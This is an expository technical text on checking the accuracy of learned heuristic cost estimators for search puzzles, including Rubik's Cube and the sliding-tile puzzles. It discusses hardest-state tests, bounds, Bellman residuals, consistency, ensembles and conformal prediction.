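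An optimal solver finds the exact cost of one chosen state at a time, so it works on puzzles with far too many states to list. For Rubik's Cube, Agostinelli and colleagues used one that relies on 182 gigabytes of precomputed tables. It took 2.2 seconds on average for a random cube but 13,561 seconds, almost four hours, for each cube that needs 26 turns. On the 15 puzzle, the time rose from 0.002 seconds for random positions to about one second for the hardest. A time limit on the solver may therefore exclude the high-cost states that the test needs. For the 24 puzzle, the average was over an hour and the slowest position took five days. No practical optimal solver exists for the 35 puzzle, so a test has to use bounds on the true cost instead.

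Some puzzles have states whose high cost is known from a proof or an earlier search. These states need no new labeling, but they are few and not typical. *Known Distance-20 Positions in the Half-Turn Metric* provides a main list of cube positions, with a half turn counted as one move, and a second list of all known positions at 24 or more quarter turns. It warns that the main list comes from a search through related groups of positions, so apparent patterns may only reflect where the search looked. An estimator's score on such a list may also reflect where the search looked, rather than how well the estimator handles high-cost states in general.

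### The hardest known states

Agostinelli and colleagues tested DeepCubeA on both random positions and the hardest known ones for two puzzles.

| Test set | Positions | Shortest possible (average) | DeepCubeA (average) | Solved optimally | States generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube, random | 1,000 | 20.67 | 21.50 | 60.3% | 6.6 million |
| Rubik's Cube, 26 turns | 3 | 26.00 | 26.00 | 100% | 5.3 million |
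| 15 puzzle, random | 500 | 52.02 | 52.03 | 99.4% | 3.9 million |
| 15 puzzle, 80 moves | 17 | 80.00 | 82.82 | 17.65% | 27.6 million |

DeepCubeA did better on the hardest cubes than on random ones, and its search generated fewer states. On the 15 puzzle, it did worse on the hardest positions, finding a shortest solution for only 3 of 17. The other 14 solutions were about 3.4 moves too long on average, and the search generated seven times as many states as on random positions.

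The cube result is much weaker evidence. The three cubes are the same position in three orientations, so they amount to little more than one test. Even if they were independent, a solver that finds optimal solutions for 60.3% of cubes would do so for all three 22% of the time. The position is also unusually symmetrical. Rotating the whole cube produces only three versions of it, compared with 24 for a typical position. All 12 face turns bring it closer to the goal, so the search cannot make a wrong first move.

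Seventeen positions are also a small sample, but chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 99.4% to 17.65%. The length of the solutions cannot explain it either. If the only cause of failure were a small, constant risk of a mistake at each move, the success rate would fall only to about 99.1% at 80 moves. Something else about these positions must make them harder for the estimator, the search or both.

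It is less clear that the training cost range is the cause. The training scrambles for the 15 puzzle had up to 500 moves, so the scramble limit did not exclude 80-move positions. Only 17 of the puzzle's 10 trillion states are that hard, so training almost certainly never included one, and they were probably at least a few moves out of range. But states just below 80 moves are also extremely rare, so the network would have had little practice with such hard positions even if its range had reached 80. The 17 positions alone cannot separate the effect of range from the effect of rarity, but a test could do so by removing all states above, say, 50 moves from training and comparing the result with a full-range control.

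A known formula can supply a hard state for puzzles of any size. In *CayleyPy RL*, Chervov and colleagues tested their models on a puzzle whose moves shift a row of $n$ items or swap the first two. Their only test arrangement was the reversed row shifted by two places, which they believe is the farthest from the goal. Exhaustive search confirmed this for $n$ up to 14 and gave a distance of $n(n-1)/2$ moves each time. They also gave an explicit solution of that length for every $n$. Antiufeev (2026) has since published a proof that no shorter solution exists, in *A Lower Bound for the Diameter of Cayley Graph*, so the arrangement's distance no longer rests on a conjecture. Another arrangement might still be farther away. *CayleyPy Growth* (2025) lists the maximum distance as a conjecture, and the best upper limit that Chervov and colleagues proved is $3n$ moves above the conjectured value.

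The models solved the test arrangement fairly reliably up to $n = 28$, where the true cost is 378 moves, and found shortest solutions after some tuning. From there up to $n = 44$, where the true cost is 946, they found a solution only occasionally. The test shows where the whole system stops working, but it uses only one arrangement per puzzle size. If the researchers tuned the settings on that same arrangement, the shortest solutions are also weaker evidence about other hard arrangements.

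Chervov and colleagues then used knowledge specific to this puzzle to change one line of the beam search, which raised the workable size to about $n = 100$. The improvement came from the search, so it is not evidence that the estimates had become more accurate.

In the 8-puzzle, the estimator stuck at 20 is admissible, so A\* with this estimator finds a shortest solution for every one of the 126,638 out-of-range states, even though none of their estimates is correct. Because the puzzle is so small, crossing the plateau takes fewer than a thousand expansions even from a state at 31 moves, and a computer does this in a fraction of a second. The plateau therefore can't be detected from the success rate, which would be 100%.

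Tests on the hardest states can still provide direct evidence about the estimator if the developer records its predictions as well as the solutions. Every state along a shortest solution has a known true cost, so one 80-move solution of the 15 puzzle provides a state at each cost from 80 down to 0. Comparing the predictions with these costs shows where the estimates begin to fall below them. States on the same path resemble each other, so the developer should treat the 17 solutions as 17 observations rather than counting each of their more than a thousand states separately.

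## Checks when the true cost is unknown

Nobody can calculate an estimator's signed errors on puzzles as large as the 35 puzzle, because the true costs are unknown. A developer can still check the predictions against conditions that true costs always satisfy. A violation proves that at least one prediction is wrong, while other checks give only statistical warnings.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose an admissible heuristic gives a lower bound $l(s)$ and a known path to the goal has cost $u(s)$. Then

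$$l(s) \;\le\; h^*(s) \;\le\; u(s).$$

A prediction outside $[l(s), u(s)]$ is wrong by at least its distance to the nearer bound.

The *Manhattan distance*, the sum of each tile's distance in squares from its target, is a simple lower bound for sliding puzzles. It is admissible because each move shifts one tile by one square. Over random positions it averages 14 for the 8-puzzle and 37 for the 15-puzzle, while the true costs average about 22 and 53. On most 15-puzzle positions, the check would therefore expose an estimator stuck at 20. The same estimator would usually pass on the 8-puzzle, although it is wrong on 70% of the states. An estimator stuck at 45 would usually pass on the 15-puzzle too.

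The number of scramble moves is an upper bound that costs nothing to obtain. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* uses it to correct a network after training. It finds the largest amount by which any prediction exceeds the scramble length $d$ on a set of validation states,

$$\delta = \max_s \max\{0,\ h(s) - d(s)\},$$

and subtracts $\delta$ from every prediction. The paper describes this offset as conservative because the scramble may be longer than the true cost, but this has the opposite effect. Since $h^*(s) \le d(s)$, the measured excess $h(s) - d(s)$ can only understate the real one. If a 10-move scramble ends 4 moves from the goal and the network predicts 9, the prediction is 5 too high but adds nothing to $\delta$. The corrected network can therefore still overestimate costs, even on the validation states.

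Solving many random positions can give a probable upper limit on the number of moves needed to solve any position of a puzzle. *A Demigod's Number for the Rubik's Cube* (Merino and Subercaseaux, 2026) reports solving 500,000 random cube positions with a fast solver that does not guarantee shortest solutions. The length of each solution is an upper bound on the fewest moves needed from that position. The solutions averaged 18.32 moves, counting a half turn as one move, and none was longer than 20.

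The average limits the maximum because the cube graph looks the same from every position. Let $u$ and $v$ be two positions at the maximum distance $D$. For any third position $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$D \;\le\; d(u,x) + d(x,v).$$

Averaged over all $x$, each term on the right is the mean distance $\mu$, so $D$ is at most about $2\mu$.

A few very distant positions could raise the mean without appearing in the sample, so Merino and Subercaseaux bound their effect. If at least 0.03% of positions needed more than 20 moves, the chance that 500,000 draws would miss them all would be below $10^{-65}$. A standard beginner's method solves any cube within 205 moves, so if fewer than 0.03% of positions are that distant, they add at most 0.06 to the mean. With another 0.1 allowed for sampling error, the mean is at most 18.48 and the maximum at most 36. If the maximum were 37 or more, the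 probability of results like these would be below $10^{-10}$. The computation took less than five hours on a laptop.

A prediction above 36 is therefore almost certainly wrong, although this limit is loose, since the true maximum is 20. A stricter check is to average the estimator's predictions for random cubes. If the result is clearly above 18.32, the estimator overestimates on average.

The argument fails without the cube's symmetry. Suppose 10,000 places all connect directly to one another, and a line of 100 more places is attached to one of them. The mean distance between two places is about 2, but the maximum is 101.

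### The Bellman residual

Keeping its sign, the Bellman residual is

$$r(s) = h(s) - \min_a \left[\, c(s,a) + h(T(s,a)) \,\right].$$

For the 8-puzzle estimator stuck at 20, the residual is zero for states up to 20 moves from the goal. For every state further away, the best neighbour's prediction is also 20, so the residual is $20 - 21 = -1$. The negative residual is easy to spot, but it doesn't show the size of the error. It is −1 at 21 moves, where the prediction is 1 too low, and also at 31 moves, where the prediction is 11 too low.

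Residuals add up to the error along a path. Start at $s_0$ and always move to the neighbour with the lowest total. At each step, $h(s_i) = r(s_i) + c_i + h(s_{i+1})$. If the path reaches the goal, adding these equations cancels every prediction except the first, which equals the path's cost plus its residuals. The path costs at least $h^*(s_0)$, so the signed error is at least the sum of the residuals. A similar sum along a cheapest path gives an upper limit:

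$$\sum_{\text{path followed}} r(s_i) \;\le\; h(s_0) - h^*(s_0) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{cheapest path}} r(s_i).$$

DeepCubeA's typical training gap is about 0.224 moves. If the residuals over 26 turns were all that large and had the same sign, they would add up to an error of about 5.8 moves.

An estimator can have a residual of zero at almost every state and still be inaccurate. For example, adding 5 to an exact estimator at every state except the goal raises both the prediction and its target by 5 at states more than one move from the goal, so the residual there stays at zero. At states one move from the goal, the prediction is 6 but the target is still 1, so the residual is 5. On Rubik's Cube, only 12 positions have this nonzero residual, so the test sample should always include the states next to the goal.

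*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in trained networks. The networks predicted the rewards that a fixed policy would collect on five simulated robots. One method minimised the residual directly, and the other trained on bootstrapped targets. The data came from the same policy with five levels of added noise. In all 25 combinations of robot and noise level, the networks with lower residuals predicted the values less accurately. For the humanoid robot at the lowest noise level, direct minimisation gave a mean squared residual of 0.53 and an average error of 69% of the typical true value, while bootstrapped targets gave a residual of 138 and an error of 3%.

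A small Bellman residual can hide a large value error. Neighbouring states often have errors in the same direction, which cancel in the residual. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average residual of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. A recorded dataset also may not include what happens after the next state, in which case the network can assign that state whatever value makes the residual zero.

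The residual was more useful when the data came from the policy itself without added noise. In that case, among networks trained with the same algorithm, those with lower residuals tended to have more accurate values. A developer can therefore use the residual to compare versions of one estimator, but not to choose between training methods.

### Neighbours, waypoints and mirror images

A state's true cost is never more than the cost of a step plus the true cost from the next state. A *consistent* estimator satisfies the same condition, $h(s) \le c(s,t) + h(t)$, for every step from $s$ to $t$. If a step costs the same in both directions, the true costs of the two states differ by at most the cost of that step, and so do a consistent estimator's predictions. Suppose two cube states are one turn apart and their predictions are 14 and 17. The predictions differ by 3 moves, but the true costs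 can differ by at most 1, so at least one prediction is wrong by at least one move.

*Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses this inequality as a training constraint and notes that every consistent heuristic is admissible. Adding the inequalities along a lowest-cost path gives $h(s) \le h^*(s) + h(\text{goal})$, and $h(\text{goal})$ is zero, so $h(s) \le h^*(s)$. The proof needs the inequality to hold at every step of that path, so checking it on a sample of neighbouring pairs does not prove admissibility.

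A constant estimator satisfies the step inequality everywhere, and so does the 8-puzzle estimator stuck at 20. A stricter check detects both failures on sliding puzzles, and on the cube when counting quarter turns, because every move there changes the true cost by exactly 1. If two neighbouring states have nearly equal predictions, at least one prediction is wrong.

A\* needs to reopen states only if the estimator is inconsistent, so counting reopenings during a search is another check that takes little compute. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* reports an average of 0.00 reopenings and concludes that its networks are consistent in practice. This is weak evidence, because a constant estimator would cause no reopenings either.

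When an estimator takes both a state and a goal, the triangle inequality provides another test, because the predicted cost of a whole trip should not exceed the sum of the predictions for its two legs. If the predictions are 20 and 25 for the legs and 60 for the whole trip, the sizes of the three errors add up to at least 15. The test is most informative when both legs are within the training range and the whole trip is beyond it. It can show that a long estimate is too high compared with short ones, but an estimator that returns the true distance capped at 10 steps passes even though it underestimates longer trips. A quasimetric network always passes, so the test cannot detect its errors.

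Symmetry gives an even simpler check, because a cube and its mirror image have the same true cost. Agostinelli and colleagues had DeepCubeA solve mirrored versions of their test cubes. It found the mirror image of its original solution for 58.3% of them and a different solution of the same length for 69.5% of the rest. The lengths therefore differed for about 13% of the cubes, and in each of those pairs at least one solution was longer than necessary. An optimal solver had shown that 39.7% of the original solutions were too long, so the mirror test could have flagged at most a third of those. A developer can also compare the estimator's predictions for a cube and its mirror image without solving either.

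### Predictions that pile up

A plateau shows up as a narrow peak in a histogram of predictions, often near the highest training label. The check compares the share of predictions near that label on the training data with the share when the estimator is in use. For the 8-puzzle estimator, 31% of the states within 20 moves of the goal have the label 20, but the estimator returns 20 for 79% of random states from the whole puzzle.

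The peak may instead be near the mean label, if the network falls back to the average, or near $1/(1-\gamma)$, if discounting compresses the values. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, the predicted probability of the last output bin can be used as the warning signal.

Correct predictions can also cluster in a narrow range. Most Rubik's Cube positions are 20 or 21 quarter turns from solved, so even an exact estimator would give one of those two values for most positions.

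In *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics*, Marom and Rosman (2020) use a similar threshold during training. When a prediction reaches the 95th percentile of the training costs, they replace the network's own uncertainty estimate, which can be very inaccurate on unfamiliar states, with a fixed value. The rule misses any high-cost state with a low prediction. If the threshold is 40 and a state 60 moves from the goal has a prediction of 35, the program treats it as familiar.

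### Predicted and realised cost

When an agent reaches the goal, the cost of the steps it took after state $s_i$ is the *realised cost*

$$G_i = \sum_{j \ge i} c_j.$$

If actions have predictable results, the realised cost $G_i$ is at least $h^*(s_i)$, so a prediction above $G_i$ must be too high. A prediction below $G_i$ may be too low, or the agent may have taken a detour. For example, if the prediction is 30, the realised cost is 45, and a longer search finds a path that costs 32, then the prediction is at most 2 too low and the agent's route cost at least 13 more than necessary.

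In reinforcement learning, the realised cost is the cost of following the agent's own policy, not the optimal one, so it is the right check for a value function meant to predict that policy's results. Fujimoto and colleagues obtained their true values by running the policy in the simulator. When outcomes are random, the estimate must be compared with an average over many runs.

Failed episodes are censored, because they show only that the cost exceeds the step limit. Suppose ten episodes each have a predicted cost of 40. Six reach the goal at an average cost of 42, and four stop at a limit of 100 steps. Averaging only the successful episodes makes the predictions look 2 too low. Counting each failure as 100 raises the average cost to 65.2, so the predictions are on average at least 25 too low for this policy.

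An agent can also detect a problem before the trip ends by tracking the sum of the cost so far and the current prediction. This total stays constant if the predictions are exact and the agent follows an optimal path. If the agent starts 26 moves from the goal and the estimator keeps predicting 20, the total rises from 20 to 26 over the first six steps. A wrong turn also raises the total, so a rise does not identify the cause.

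Executed paths are a biased sample of states. A search tends to select states with low predicted costs, so it may never visit the states whose costs the estimator overestimates most.

### Ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

Another warning sign is disagreement between networks trained from different random starting weights, measured by the spread of their predictions for each state. This spread can reveal errors that depend on the starting weights, such as the false short links in replay-buffer graphs, but not errors that every network shares.

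The networks in an ensemble often plateau together. They usually train on the same labels with the same objective and output format, so an output ceiling or a pull towards the average label affects them all. For example, five networks might predict 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 for a state 31 moves from the goal. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 0.16, but their average is 11 moves too low.

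Training networks on different cost ranges could reveal the plateau. If a network trained on costs up to 15 moves predicts 15 for a state, and one trained on costs up to 20 predicts 20 for the same state, the predictions probably depend on the training cutoff.

Marom and Rosman distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy labels from uncertainty caused by missing data. To measure the second kind, they train a *Bayesian neural network*, which stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. They draw 100 sets of weights and compute the variance of the resulting predictions. To create a training task, they step backwards from the goal until this variance reaches a threshold.

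In a short training run on the 15 puzzle, this method produced an estimator that solved 60.6% of the test tasks. The best alternative, which lengthened the random walks by a fixed number of moves each round, solved 51.4%. The variance was therefore useful for choosing what to learn next.

Marom and Rosman also use uncertainty to lower the estimates during search. If the network predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate is the value that the true cost should exceed with probability $\alpha$. With $\mu = 50$, $\sigma = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the estimate is $50 - 1.645 \times 3 \approx 45.1$. The table shows results on 100 standard 15-puzzle tasks.

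| Estimate | Average excess cost | Shortest solutions found | States generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to predict only a mean | 10.8% | 10.9% | 3.1 million |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 3.4% | 52.3% | 5.3 million |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 2.5% | 65.2% | 29.3 million |
| $\alpha = 0.95$ | 2.2% | 67.8% | 78.8 million |
| Manhattan distance | 0% | 100% | 363 million |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the search uses the unadjusted predicted mean, yet the excess cost has already fallen from 10.8% to 3.4%. So most of the improvement probably comes from training, where cautious estimates led to shorter plans and therefore better labels.

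The chosen probability $\alpha$ of not overestimating applies to each state separately. If errors were independent, $\alpha = 0.9$ would give a $0.9^{53} \approx 0.4\%$ chance of no overestimate along a 53-move solution. The actual results were much better, but the choice of $\alpha$ guarantees very little about a whole solution.

For the final tests, Marom and Rosman assumed the uncertainty from missing data was negligible and used only the uncertainty from noisy labels, so these results do not show that the variance can flag out-of-range states in use.

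Ordinary squared-error training assumes the same uncertainty for every state. Núñez-Molina and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because costs are harder to predict for states further from the goal. An uncertainty estimate that does not grow with distance from the goal is therefore suspicious.

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set an upper limit on the true cost that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a developer knows the true costs of 99 calibration states. They calculate how far each prediction falls below the true cost, sort these shortfalls, and call the 90th smallest $q$. If a new state comes from the same distribution, its shortfall is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so its true cost is at most $h(s) + q$ with a probability of at least 90%.

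The guarantee fails when test costs exceed every calibration cost, because the new state no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration states. If the developer calibrates the stuck estimator on 8-puzzle states up to 20 moves, every shortfall is zero and so is $q$. The method then gives an upper limit of 20 moves for all 126,638 states that need more than 20, so the limit is always wrong. Giving some calibration states more weight cannot help, because all of their shortfalls are zero.

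The offset $\delta$ in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* has the same limitation. If the researcher had used true costs for 10,000 validation states, a new state from the same distribution would have at most a 1 in 10,001 chance of being overestimated by more than any of them. The paper applies similar reasoning to states outside the validation distribution, which the argument does not cover.

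Including some high-cost states in the calibration set does not fully solve the problem either. The 90% is an average over all states, so the limit can hold for every easy state and fail for the hardest tenth.

### Which check to use when

The table suggests an order based on when each check becomes possible.

| Stage | Check | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Residuals, neighbours, waypoints and mirror images on sampled states | Search further from the flagged states, and collect labels if many are of the same kind |
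| At each prediction | Lower bound | Use the bound instead |
| Across many predictions | Pile-up and disagreement between networks | Collect labels for the states concerned |
| When a search finds a path | Upper bound | Use an admissible heuristic if the solution must be optimal |
| After the agent acts | Realised cost, including failed episodes | Search for a shorter path, then collect labels if the gap remains |

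Searching further means looking several moves ahead and taking the lowest total of path cost and prediction. If the estimator is stuck at 20, looking six moves ahead corrects the estimate for a state 26 moves from the goal, but only raises it to 26 for a state 60 moves away. Searching further therefore works best for local errors and for states near the edge of the training range.

Taking the higher of the prediction and the lower bound corrects only underestimates that fall below the bound. Marom and Rosman do this on three larger problems, including the 24 puzzle. This method leaves overestimates unchanged, so a search that needs a guarantee on solution cost has to use the admissible heuristic alone. On the 15 puzzle, search with the Manhattan distance, an admissible heuristic, generated about 12 times as many states as search with the learned estimate at $\alpha = 0.9$.

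Labels are most useful for states in the pile-up. The developer can run a slower solver on a sample of these states and record a proven lower bound for any it can't solve, then retrain with the new labels and check whether the peak moves. If it moves up with the highest label, the old predictions were stuck at a ceiling. If it stays in place, the true costs probably do cluster there.
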